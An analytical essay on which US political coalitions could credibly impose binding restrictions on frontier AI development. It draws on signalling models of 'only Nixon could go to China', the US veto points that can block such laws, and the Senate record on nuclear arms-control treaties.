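# Which political coalitions can credibly impose restrictions on frontier AI development

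## What counts as a restriction and who would have to agree to it

Richard Nixon toured the People's Republic of China from 21 to 28 February 1972. He was the first US president to visit it, and his trip ended 23 years without official diplomatic ties between the two governments. Nixon was a hawk, a politician known for favouring military strength and confrontation, and he had made his name hunting communists at home. The trip popularised the saying "only Nixon could go to China", which people now apply to any large reform that comes from the side they expected to oppose it. The Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China* traces the saying to a December 1971 interview in which Mike Mansfield, who led the Democrats in the Senate, said that "perhaps only a Nixon" could have made the break and got away with it. Nixon told Mao Zedong much the same when they met, saying that in America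 "those on the right can do what those on the left talk about", according to the American record in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *Mao Zedong meets Richard Nixon, February 21, 1972*.

The Wilson Center essay makes a good case that the saying isn't true of Nixon himself. In April 1971 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, invited Senator Mansfield to China before he invited Nixon, and Nixon then intervened to delay Mansfield's trip until two months after his own. Mansfield had been urging engagement with Beijing since 1968 and won re-election in 1970 with more than 60 per cent of the vote. Nixon's record didn't silence the right, either. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley travelled with the press corps and attacked the trip in print, though few Americans seem to have listened. So a Democrat could probably have gone, but a weaker claim still holds, that the trip hurt Nixon less politically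 than it would have hurt a dove, a politician known for favouring negotiation. Mansfield had reason to think so, since he remembered Republicans blaming Harry Truman for "losing" China to Mao in 1949.

Unlike most reforms, Nixon's trip to Beijing needed nobody's vote. Many people in the United States can block a binding restriction on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. A binding restriction is a legal duty or prohibition on developing or releasing such models, enforced by penalties or orders. Which coalitions could get one adopted and keep it in force depends partly on what kind of restriction they want.

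### What frontier AI means in law

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which companies signed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses nearly the same definition and calls it a moving benchmark. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, followed by Meta, Microsoft and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

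A moving benchmark is hard to enforce because a company has to know in advance whether a law applies to it, so legislators have used fixed numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that count includes later rounds of training as well as the first. The law's main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union sets its threshold for the heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and lets its AI Office add smaller models by name.

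Lowering a training-compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would cover many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that put three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Both counts are probably low, since developers seldom publish the figure. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised an objection that applies to any such threshold when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models may turn out to be just as dangerous, and that a rule that ignores them could give the public false comfort.

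### Six kinds of restriction, from mild to severe

Only legally binding rules count as restrictions here. Voluntary promises such as the Seoul commitments do not, because the twenty companies that made them cannot be taken to court for breaking them. The binding kinds are roughly as follows.

1. Reporting duties oblige a developer to publish how it manages severe risks and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Under SB 53, a developer typically has 15 days to report a serious incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to life.

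2. Outside testing brings in a checker whom the company does not employ. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which obliges the leading developers to undergo annual independent audits. The auditors' job, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), is to confirm that a company complies with its own published safety standards. That is a good deal less than testing the model against a standard that someone else wrote.

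3. A power to order corrections or halt a release lets officials step in when they judge a model dangerous. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a July 2026 bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

4. Licensing reverses the default, so that a developer may not proceed until the government says yes. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Donald Trump went out of his way to disclaim the idea in an order of June 2026, which, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes it, authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

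5. Limits on computing power restrict the specialised chips that developers need to train and run models. The existing example is US export control on advanced chips, which constrains Chinese developers. (The 10^26 figure in California is no such limit. A company may train as large a model as it likes, and crossing the line only brings duties with it.)

6. A pause stops the work. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to halt the development of advanced AI, ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) outright, and threaten violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*.

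The ranking is rough, because a mild-sounding power can restrict developers more than a severe-sounding one. Chip export controls barely affect American AI labs, but an order against a single company can take its products off the market overnight. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress argues that this episode, together with the government's later request that OpenAI limit a launch, created a de facto licensing system about ten days after Trump had disclaimed one.

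The restrictions that legislatures have enacted are mild. CSIS reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that the heaviest proposals failed, while those resembling existing company practice became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down entirely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included that requirement. New York's legislators dropped even audits from their bill, and California's made them optional.

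### Who can say no

A federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, which is 218 votes if all 435 members take part. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. The main exception is budget reconciliation, which lets tax and spending measures pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so a rule on how companies test their models would be hard to include.

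Before Congress can vote on a restriction, someone has to schedule the vote. The Constitution doesn't say who, but in practice the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader decide which bills reach the floor, and a bill with support in both parties can wait for months. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

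The president can veto any AI bill that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance, and Congress has overridden fewer than one in twenty vetoes since the first presidency. The veto is the most important obstacle until January 2029. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, so the country is entering a period of divided government. Democrats will control the schedule in Congress, but they are far short of two-thirds, so any AI law they pass needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

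A treaty with a foreign government needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The House has no vote unless carrying out the treaty requires new legislation or money. Presidents often avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both chambers to pass an ordinary law approving the agreement, or by signing it on their own authority. An agreement signed on the president's authority alone is easy to make, but it is also easy for the next president to abandon.

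The same tradeoff applies to executive orders. An order needs only the president's signature, which is why presidents use them when Congress stalls. But a president can mostly only direct agencies to use powers and money that Congress has already given them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Trump's June order relies on existing funds and asks companies to volunteer their models for review. A later president can also rescind an order. Joe Biden signed his order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The computing threshold that Biden's order set for the most powerful models is still the reference point for most of the state bills.

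Courts can strike down a restriction after it has been adopted. A developer might argue that a duty to publish safety documents compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts, or that a state law interferes with interstate commerce. Against a federal agency, it would more likely argue that Congress never granted the power the agency is using. That argument has some force against the June export controls, which, according to the Center for American Progress, rest on no explicit grant of authority from Congress over the release of AI models.

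States can restrict AI without federal approval, because a state bill needs only the legislature and the governor. But a federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. Congress can preempt state laws and a president acting alone generally cannot, so Trump has had to work indirectly. In December 2025 he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt existing and future state laws. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. Preemption makes it harder to tell who favours restriction, because a federal law with weak duties and broad preemption could leave AI companies with fewer obligations than they already have in California and Illinois.

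### Four tests of a coalition

Getting a measure enacted is only part of imposing it credibly. Four separate things can go wrong, and each one gives a test.

The first test is whether a coalition has the votes to get its measure past everyone who can block it. California's SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

The next test is belief, meaning whether voters, legislators or a foreign government take the sponsor's support as evidence that the measure is needed and sincere. Nixon's reputation is supposed to have helped him here, and *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models the effect formally. AI companies have struggled with this test. When the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump's allies among venture capitalists took it for a ploy by the dominant firms to write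 rules in their own favour. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told the laboratory heads to slow themselves down.

The test of enforcement is whether anyone will apply the rule, including to the sponsor's friends. In Illinois only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $3 million for a repeat violation, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the level at which California's main duties begin.

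Durability is survival past the next election or change of leader. Biden's order lasted under fifteen months.

A coalition can have the power to impose restrictions but fail to convince people of its motives, or roughly the reverse. The June 2026 export controls needed no votes, and the government enforced them at once. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months, so critics could read the controls as a vendetta as easily as a judgement about danger. Few people doubt that Sanders means it when he calls for a pause, but his bill has no visible path past a Republican president. His support also tells sceptics little about AI, since he already wants to restrain large companies.

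As of December 2026, the presumed supporters of AI restrictions are congressional Democrats, especially progressives, and the leaders of some AI companies, notably Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The presumed opponents are Trump, Speaker Mike Johnson and the president's allies in venture capital. Both parties are split. Democrats disagree about whether to halt advanced AI or only supervise it. Among Republicans, Hawley is investigating the "existential risk" of advanced AI, and the Senate leader, John Thune, has worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan for testing and reporting. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that in the House, the Republican Nathaniel Moran has joined two Democrats to found a caucus on AI safety.

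Public opinion does little to decide between them. The same Newsweek article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but "guardrails" could mean anything from an annual reporting requirement to a pause.

These presumptions determine who counts as a likely sponsor of a measure, meaning a politician or party whom people expect to favour it, and who counts as an unlikely one. An unlikely sponsor who proposes or enacts the measure anyway acts against type. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for a Michigan Senate seat, did this in a small way in September 2026, when he said Amodei's warning had persuaded him that "we must slow down development" until government could catch up.

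## Why voters may trust a politician who acts against type

Mike Rogers' call for a slowdown gave voters a reason to listen that a progressive Democrat could not have given them, because they did not expect it from a Trump ally. Some may have wondered what he had found out. The economists Cukierman and Tommasi developed that intuition into a formal argument and also showed when a surprising sponsor should fail to persuade anyone.

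The same policy has different results in different circumstances, and a government usually learns of a change in circumstances before the public does, because specialists and intelligence services report to it. Most voters never become experts on any one policy, because the effort would outweigh the benefit to them, and they have to vote years before many policies show results. They therefore treat the proposal itself as evidence of what the government knows.

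The strength of that evidence depends on who makes the proposal. Suppose a party that has long distrusted large technology companies proposes a licence for frontier AI. Voters can't tell whether it has seen alarming test results or is doing what it always wanted to do. If a party that has long opposed regulation makes the same proposal, its old convictions can't explain it, so a change in circumstances becomes the more likely explanation.

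### The referendum game

The simpler of Cukierman and Tommasi's two models is a game between a governing party and the voters. The party may put one proposal to a referendum. If it proposes nothing, or loses, the status quo stays. They use "referendum" loosely, for any case in which a leader needs the approval of the public or some powerful group, and they note that such groups have expressed disapproval in ways ranging from binding votes to assassination.

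Policies lie along a line, with the status quo at 0. Each person has an ideal point on the line and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point. A person's utility is

−|z − (c + g)|

where z is the policy that results, c is the person's own taste, and g is a shift that moves everybody's ideal point by the same amount. The authors illustrate g with Israel. Israelis differ over how much land they would give up for peace, but if a given concession becomes likelier to bring peace, hawks and doves alike become willing to give up somewhat more.

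The median voter, who has half the electorate on either side and so decides the vote, has a taste of 0. The two parties have tastes of −e and e. The shift g equals −a with probability p, a with probability p, and 0 with probability 1 − 2p. Everyone knows these probabilities, but only the party in office sees which value occurred. It then proposes −x or x, or does nothing, and the voters decide.

Cukierman and Tommasi prove that under three conditions each party can pass only the proposal that its own ideology would normally lead it to oppose. The party at −e gets x through and loses with −x. The party at e gets −x through and loses with x. The conditions are:

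1. a − e > x/2. The change in circumstances has to be large enough to overcome a party's own taste. Otherwise the party that usually opposes −x would go on preferring the status quo even when g = −a, and would never propose it.

2. e > x/2. The party's taste has to be strong enough that it pushes its favourite policy even when nothing has changed. This is what damages its credibility, and the authors compare it to crying wolf.

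3. p < 1/3. A real change has to be rare enough that voters who hear the usual proposal from the usual party suspect habit.

### An example with AI

Let a = 2, e = 1, x = 1 and p = 0.2, which satisfies all three conditions. Here −x means "restrict AI" and x means "loosen the existing rules". Then g = −2 means AI has turned out more dangerous than people thought, and g = 2 means it has turned out safer. The party at −1 is the likely sponsor of a restriction, and the party at 1 is the unlikely one.

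| Circumstances | Chance | Median voter prefers to | Likely sponsor proposes to | Unlikely sponsor proposes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more dangerous (g = −2) | 0.2 | restrict | restrict | restrict |
| No change (g = 0) | 0.6 | leave things alone | restrict | loosen |
| AI safer (g = 2) | 0.2 | loosen | loosen | loosen |

In a simple example, the party likely to sponsor a restriction holds office on 100 occasions. AI has become more dangerous on 20 of them, has not changed on 60, and has become safer on 20. The party proposes a restriction unless AI has become safer, so it makes 80 proposals, and AI has become more dangerous in only 20 of those cases. Voters who hear a proposal therefore put the chance that AI has become more dangerous at 20/80, or 0.25. In general, if AI has probability p of becoming more dangerous and the same probability of becoming safer, that chance is p/(1 − p).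 The median voter gains 1 unit of utility from a restriction if AI has become more dangerous and loses 1 unit if nothing has changed, so she votes yes only if she thinks the chance of greater danger is above 0.5, and at 0.25 she votes no.

The unlikely sponsor, when in office, proposes a restriction on only 20 occasions out of 100, and the danger is real every time. Voters therefore believe the danger is real with probability 1, and the restriction passes, even though the restriction and the danger are the same as under a more likely sponsor.

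The unlikely sponsor's proposal is a costly signal, because the sponsor would lose by making it insincerely. If there were no danger, the sponsor's ideal point would be 1, and passing a restriction at −1 would move policy from one unit away from that point to two. A likely sponsor would gain by bluffing, so voters do not trust its warnings. On the 20 occasions when the likely sponsor holds office and the danger is real, it reports the danger truthfully but loses the vote, and the country goes without a restriction that most voters would have wanted had they known the facts.

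Now set p = 0.4. Of 100 occasions, AI is more dangerous on 40, unchanged on 20, and safer on 40. The likely sponsor proposes a restriction on 60 occasions and is right on 40 of them, so voters think it is right with probability 0.67 and vote yes. The unlikely sponsor is still more credible, but when voters already think the danger is likely, either party can pass the measure.

That threshold requires the public to think that a real danger is likelier than no change, which is a stricter test than being worried about AI. In the game, a high p makes both dangerous and reassuring news likely, so no news is unlikely. Suppose instead that voters give danger a chance of 0.4, no change 0.5 and good news 0.1. The likely sponsor proposes restrictions in the first two cases, so the proposal is right 40 times in 90, or 0.44, and it fails. The people who can block a federal law have their own estimates.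 If the median voter's p is 0.4 while the sixtieth senator's is 0.2, an unlikely sponsor can still help in the Senate.

If a is 1.2 instead of 2, the sceptical party's ideal point in a dangerous world is −0.2, so it prefers the status quo to a restriction at −1 and proposes nothing. The likely sponsor still can't convince anyone, so the restriction can't pass, even though the median voter, whose ideal point is now −1.2, would benefit from it. A danger can therefore be serious enough to justify a restriction but too small to convert the opponents whose support would persuade voters. If a is 2 again and e is 0.3, the likely sponsor leans so mildly towards restriction that it proposes one only when the danger is real, so voters believe it. A moderate with no particular history on the subject can therefore be as credible as a converted opponent.

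Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that credibility depends on both the policymaker and the policy, so the same politician can be believable on one proposal and not on another. They also point out that voters learn most when the policy that circumstances demand is furthest from the governing party's ideology. The political scientist Randall Calvert similarly found in 1985 that consulting a biased adviser can be useful, because advice that goes against the bias is very informative.

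### When the sponsor has to win an election

Presidents don't usually hold referendums, so Cukierman and Tommasi also model an ordinary election. The governing party announces a policy that it must carry out if it wins, while the challenger chooses its policy only after taking office. Both parties want power for its own sake and to enact the policies they prefer. Each party's position also drifts for internal reasons that voters can't observe, so when a left-wing government moves to the right, voters can't be sure whether it is responding to events or to a faction within the party.

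When a left-wing government moves to the right, it gains votes by coming closer to the centre. But the move also persuades voters that circumstances now favour right-wing policy, which shifts their own preferences to the right and makes the right-wing challenger more attractive. The paper calls the first the Hotelling effect, after the economist Harold Hotelling, and the second the expectation effect. Similarly, a sceptical administration that announced a tough restriction on AI would look more reasonable, but it would also suggest that the other party had been correct all along. Some voters might then prefer the party that had supported restriction from the start.

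The Hotelling effect dominates when party positions vary more than circumstances do. This condition is the electoral counterpart of p < 1/3, since both models require real changes to be rare compared with ideological ones. When it holds, left-wing parties still enact most moderate shifts to the left, and right-wing parties enact most moderate shifts to the right. The opposite party enacts most very large shifts, because the expected sponsor proposes them more often but tends to lose the election over them, and beyond a certain point cannot win with them at all.

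Policy reversals should be rare because the circumstances that call for large shifts are rare. They are more likely when a politician is confident about where the median voter stands, when the parties are not far apart, and when politicians strongly want office. The distance between the two American parties therefore makes a reversal less likely. Under the model, mild restrictions should come from a likely sponsor, as they did in Illinois under a Democratic governor. A licensing regime or a pause would be a much larger shift, and an unlikely sponsor should have a better chance of enacting it.

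*Policy Reversal* (Moen and Riis, 2010) derives the same kind of reversal from a related model. It attributes the reversal partly to the governing party's better opportunities to reveal what it knows, and partly to its reputation, which protects it when it advertises its opponents' policy. That lowers the value of Rogers' statement, because he was a candidate for the Senate who could not yet enact anything and could easily drop the idea.

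### Disputes over facts and disputes over interests

*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter 1998) distinguishes issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree once the facts were known, from issues that depend on values, on which agreement is impossible. In the model, politicians know which kind of issue they are dealing with, but voters do not. A right-wing president who adopts a left-wing policy therefore credibly signals that the policy is desirable, while a left-wing president can't send that signal because he would adopt the same policy on values alone.

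In *Candidate selection in an "only Nixon can go to China" world* (2013), a post on his economics blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen restates the idea for a general audience and separates "knowledge issues" from issues of "stubborn self-interest". The opening to China was a knowledge issue because many American hawks wanted above all to defeat communism and could be persuaded that the opening served that purpose. By contrast, he doubts that any signal could persuade the elderly to give up money from Medicare, their public health insurance, for Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children. If societies gradually settle their knowledge issues, he adds, the remaining disputes will be the stubborn ones, and a politician like Nixon will be able to do less.

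Restricting frontier AI raises both kinds of issue. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a question of fact, and a Republican who already fears such weapons might change his mind if a Republican president says it could. Whether slower development is worth the lost profits is a different kind of question. The venture capitalists who dismissed the laboratories' September appeal as a ploy may have been judging the evidence or protecting their investments. The right messenger could persuade them only if they were judging the evidence.

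Cowen and Sutter's argument also requires voters to judge a politician on the issue after seeing the results. This fits AI poorly, because voters can't see a disaster that a restriction prevented, but they can see the restriction's costs at once. Cukierman and Tommasi avoid the problem by having voters decide before any results arrive, which is probably closer to the position of someone voting on AI policy in 2026.

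### Hawks and foreign rivals

When a politician seeks an agreement with another country, the other government is an audience as well as the voters. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states that try to find out over two periods whether mutual cooperation is possible. One state has a more hawkish party and a more dovish one, and its voters choose between them after seeing what happens in the first period.

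When trust is low and continued conflict is costly, the leader most likely to start cooperating is a moderate hawk, meaning a moderate from the more hawkish party. Doves are better at getting the other side to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk started it. This may be because a dove's successor could be a hawk who distrusts the arrangement, while a hawk's domestic rivals wanted it anyway.

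That result has important qualifications. Hawks may prefer to prolong the rivalry where hard-liners dominate their party or where conflict does little harm. A tough reputation therefore enables a president to make an agreement but does not make him want one. If American leaders believe that racing China in AI does them little harm, or that they are winning, voters' willingness to accept an agreement from them is not enough reason to expect them to offer one.

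### How well the theory stands up

Cukierman and Tommasi name an obvious counterexample in Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative who privatised British state industries, a large change that fit her party's beliefs. They claim only that an unlikely sponsor is more likely to succeed in some conditions, so her case is compatible with their theory. That compatibility is also a weakness, because anyone can explain a case like hers afterwards by assuming that voters already thought the country was in trouble (a high p), and nobody measured p at the time.

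Their evidence comes mostly from Latin America, where, as the economist Dani Rodrik had noted, populist parties carried out radical market reforms. They cite John Williamson and Stephan Haggard's comparison of 13 countries, in which right-wing governments carried out the market reforms in only three. Two of those three, Chile and South Korea, were military dictatorships that did not need to persuade an electorate. Among the other eleven countries, only one had a right-wing government that carried out the reforms. Thirteen cases are few, though, and the comparison doesn't show how many left-wing governments could have made such reforms but didn't.

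The individual cases suggest that more than one mechanism was at work. In Argentina, President Raúl Alfonsín, from a centrist party, tried to privatise state companies in the 1980s and met some of his strongest resistance from trade unions tied to the rival Peronist movement. His successor, Carlos Menem, a Peronist, pushed through a much larger programme. He may have convinced people that the economy required it, but it may have mattered just as much that the main opponents of such reforms now belonged to the president's own side. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori, who had run to the left of his opponent, cut inflation from 7,650 per cent in 1990 to 57 per cent in 1992, but he also closed Congress, so his case is weak evidence for a theory about winning consent.

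The economics website Econlib (2008) offered a less flattering explanation during that year's financial crisis. Had a Democratic president proposed the $700 billion bank bail-out, the argument ran, Republicans would have cried socialism. Because a Republican proposed it, the natural opponents kept quiet out of loyalty. On this account an unlikely sponsor can pass a bad policy as easily as a good one, and afterwards the other party can extend it, since its critics have already given up the argument. (One reader replied that Nixon's price controls, another Republican break with principle, never made price controls acceptable.)

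The two explanations predict the same vote but different support afterward. Former opponents who were persuaded by the evidence should keep supporting a restriction after its sponsor leaves, while those who only kept quiet for his sake have no reason to. An unlikely sponsor may also matter simply because he often holds a veto. If Trump signed a restriction, he would remove the largest obstacle to it even if he changed no one's mind.

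Goodin (1983), in *Voting through the Looking Glass*, offered a related explanation fifteen years before the formal models appeared. He argued that political systems contain "stops" that keep left-wing politicians from going much further left than their declared positions, and right-wing politicians from going much further right than theirs. Right-wing politicians therefore have more freedom than left-wing ones to carry out left-wing policies, but less desire to. It can thus make sense to vote for the party one disagrees with. Few supporters of AI restrictions would take that advice, because it depends on a politician who seems unlikely to support restrictions actually doing so.

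The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2007) describe acting against type as one way for a president to earn trust, but say that it depends on a "lucky alignment of political stars". A country does well if its president has a warlike reputation when tensions are easing and a peaceful one when they are rising. They also cite a puzzling 1986 experiment in which hawkish participants approved of a hawkish president's dovish choices, but dovish participants did not extend the same trust to a dovish president who chose force.

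A politician can't use this kind of credibility very often. The referendum game assumes that voters know each party's taste, but real voters revise their view of a politician each time he surprises them. If voters in the earlier example with p = 0.2 think there is an even chance that the supposed sceptic secretly favoured restricting AI all along, they expect him to propose a restriction on all 20 dangerous occasions and on 30 of the 60 when nothing had changed. Their belief that AI is dangerous when he proposes a restriction then falls from 1 to 20/50, or 0.4, and the restriction fails. In this example, it passes only if voters put the chance that he secretly favoured it all along at one in three or less. A president who has reversed himself on tariffs, surveillance and immigration has probably raised more doubt than that before he gets to AI. Parties also have an interest in preventing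 such reversals. Marginal Revolution suggests that voters with strong convictions should be wary of nominating ideologues, who are best placed to betray them.

The political models also assume that the sponsor knows something the public doesn't, which is doubtful for frontier AI. The companies know most about their own AI models, and under Trump's June order they share them with the government only if they choose to. Rogers attributed his conversion to a warning from Amodei that any voter could read. His conversion may show that the warning impressed a sceptic, but it adds no evidence about AI.

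A politician whom voters already expect to favour AI restrictions can try to recruit support from the other party instead of waiting for an opponent to change position. Posner and Vermeule point to Franklin Roosevelt, who brought the Republicans Henry Stimson and Frank Knox into his wartime cabinet, and to Bill Clinton, who made the Republican William Cohen his defence secretary. Such appointees see the secret information and can blow the whistle if the president is misusing it. In the referendum game, a proposal that needed the agreement of both parties would reach voters only when the danger was real, so they would believe it completely. A bipartisan AI bill could work in the same way. But Posner and Vermeule caution that when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, members of the minority may support a bill because opposing it is pointless, in which case voters can learn nothing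 from their support.

This argument is about what voters believe and, to some extent, how they vote. In the referendum game, the median voter decides whether a policy passes, and an approved policy simply takes effect. No Senate leader has to schedule a bill, no court can strike it down, and no one has to enforce it. A converted sceptic might enforce a restriction vigorously as long as he stayed convinced. But in the game his taste stays the same and only the circumstances change, so he would be the first to want the rule gone if the danger seemed to pass, whereas a likely sponsor would keep it.

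Schultz's definite result on durability concerns cooperation between states. Posner and Vermeule make a more limited point about domestic executive orders. A president can always repeal his own order, but he may suffer politically for breaking faith with people who relied on it, and that risk can deter him even when no court would stop him. It does little to deter a successor, who made no such promise.

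## Nuclear arms control from Nixon to Obama

Nuclear arms control is a better case than Nixon's trip to Beijing for testing whether a hawk wins votes that a dove would lose, because Congress never voted on the trip. Presidents of both parties have asked the Senate to approve limits on nuclear weapons, and a treaty always needs two-thirds of the senators voting.

| Agreement | President who signed it | What it limited | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
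|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | Defences against missiles | 88–2 | 98% |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | New long-range missile launchers | 88–2 | 100% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Long-range missiles and bombers | No vote | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | Land-based missiles of intermediate range, all banned | 93–5 | 91% |
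| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | Nuclear test explosions, all banned | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT), 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Deployed long-range warheads | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | Deployed long-range warheads and launchers | 71–26 | about a third |

Nixon's two agreements, known together as SALT I, came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. He submitted the Interim Agreement to both chambers of Congress instead of treating it as a treaty, and the House passed it 329–7.

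Democratic senators voted for these agreements almost unanimously, whichever party's president had signed them. Republicans voted for them when a Republican president had signed and mostly against them when a Democrat had. Despite this pattern, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that a dove as well as a hawk can get an arms treaty through the Senate, but that a dove has to make larger concessions to do it. They write that the Democrat Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China had he beaten Nixon in 1968, but would have had to concede more.

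### What an endorsement costs

The model has three actors. The president negotiates a treaty, and the pivotal senator casts the deciding vote on it. The endorser is a legislator who specialises in defence and knows as much as the president about whether the other country will keep its word. The pivotal senator has only a rough estimate of how likely that is, so she watches what the endorser does.

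All three care about the money that the country doesn't spend on its military and about its influence abroad, which depends on how its military effort compares with its adversary's. The value each person puts on a situation is

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, f is the adversary's share, and g is the weight that the person gives to influence abroad. Hawks have a high g. Someone with a very low g would like to cut military spending even if the adversary cut nothing, and would therefore sign a treaty that he expected the adversary to break. Senators know this, and it is why they distrust a dove's treaty.

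Suppose the United States spends 0.30 of its resources on its military and the adversary spends 0.10. These figures are unrealistically high but keep the arithmetic simple. A treaty would cut American spending to 0.10 and the adversary's to 0.05, and the adversary won't accept a smaller American cut. American influence, measured as its share of the two countries' combined military spending, is now 0.75. Under the treaty it would fall to 0.67 if the adversary complied and to 0.50 if it cheated and stayed at 0.10. Everyone gains 0.20 from the money saved and loses g times the fall in influence.

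| | g | Gain if the adversary complies | Gain if the adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.6 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Pivotal senator | 1.8 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Hawkish president | 2.0 | +0.03 | −0.30 |
| Endorser | 3.0 | −0.05 | −0.55 |

The hawkish president signs only if he knows that the adversary will comply, so the pivotal senator votes yes when he signs. The dovish president gains from signing whether or not the adversary complies, so she can't infer compliance from his signature. She gains 0.05 if the treaty passes and the adversary complies, and loses 0.25 if it passes and the adversary cheats, so she has to be 83 per cent sure of compliance before she votes for his treaty. If she is 70 per cent sure, she votes no, even when the adversary would have complied.

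The dovish president can solve this by offering the endorser a concession, such as money for a new submarine, in exchange for an endorsement. The endorser dislikes the treaty either way, but a concession worth 0.05 is enough to make up for it if the adversary will comply. If the adversary will cheat, the concession has to be worth 0.55. A president with a safe treaty still gains 0.10 after making the smaller concession. A president with an unsafe one would have to give up 0.55 for a treaty worth 0.05 to him, so he doesn't try. The pivotal senator can see the concession, and if it is small, she can infer that the treaty is safe, even though she knows the president traded for the endorsement.

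Kreps and colleagues call these extra concessions the ratification premium, and partisanship raises it. If the endorser belongs to the other party and values denying the president a victory at 0.05, the concessions he requires double to 0.10. If he values it at more than 0.10, they exceed the president's entire gain, and there is no treaty. An observer can't tell such an endorser from an unusually hawkish one, because both ask for the same concessions. In the appendix, Kreps and colleagues also let the president choose how deep a cut to propose. The president's best offer is the cut preferred by someone whose hawkishness is halfway between his own and the endorser's, so the endorser shapes the treaty as well as receiving concessions.

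### What Nixon, Carter and Obama paid

Nixon also made concessions to win support for his arms control agreement. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked for new weapons in return for their support, and he agreed to pay for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway". Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and the leading hawk in either party, settled for an amendment that called for equal numbers of weapons in the next agreement. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, observed that the Republican right had "nowhere else to go".

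Jimmy Carter had a much harder time. He had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating all nuclear weapons, and he had cancelled the B-1. When he signed SALT II in June 1979, Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, who led the Senate Republicans and wanted to be president, came out against it within days. The White House then courted Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military matters. Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida said that SALT was so complicated it "hurts your head", and that most senators therefore looked for somebody to follow.

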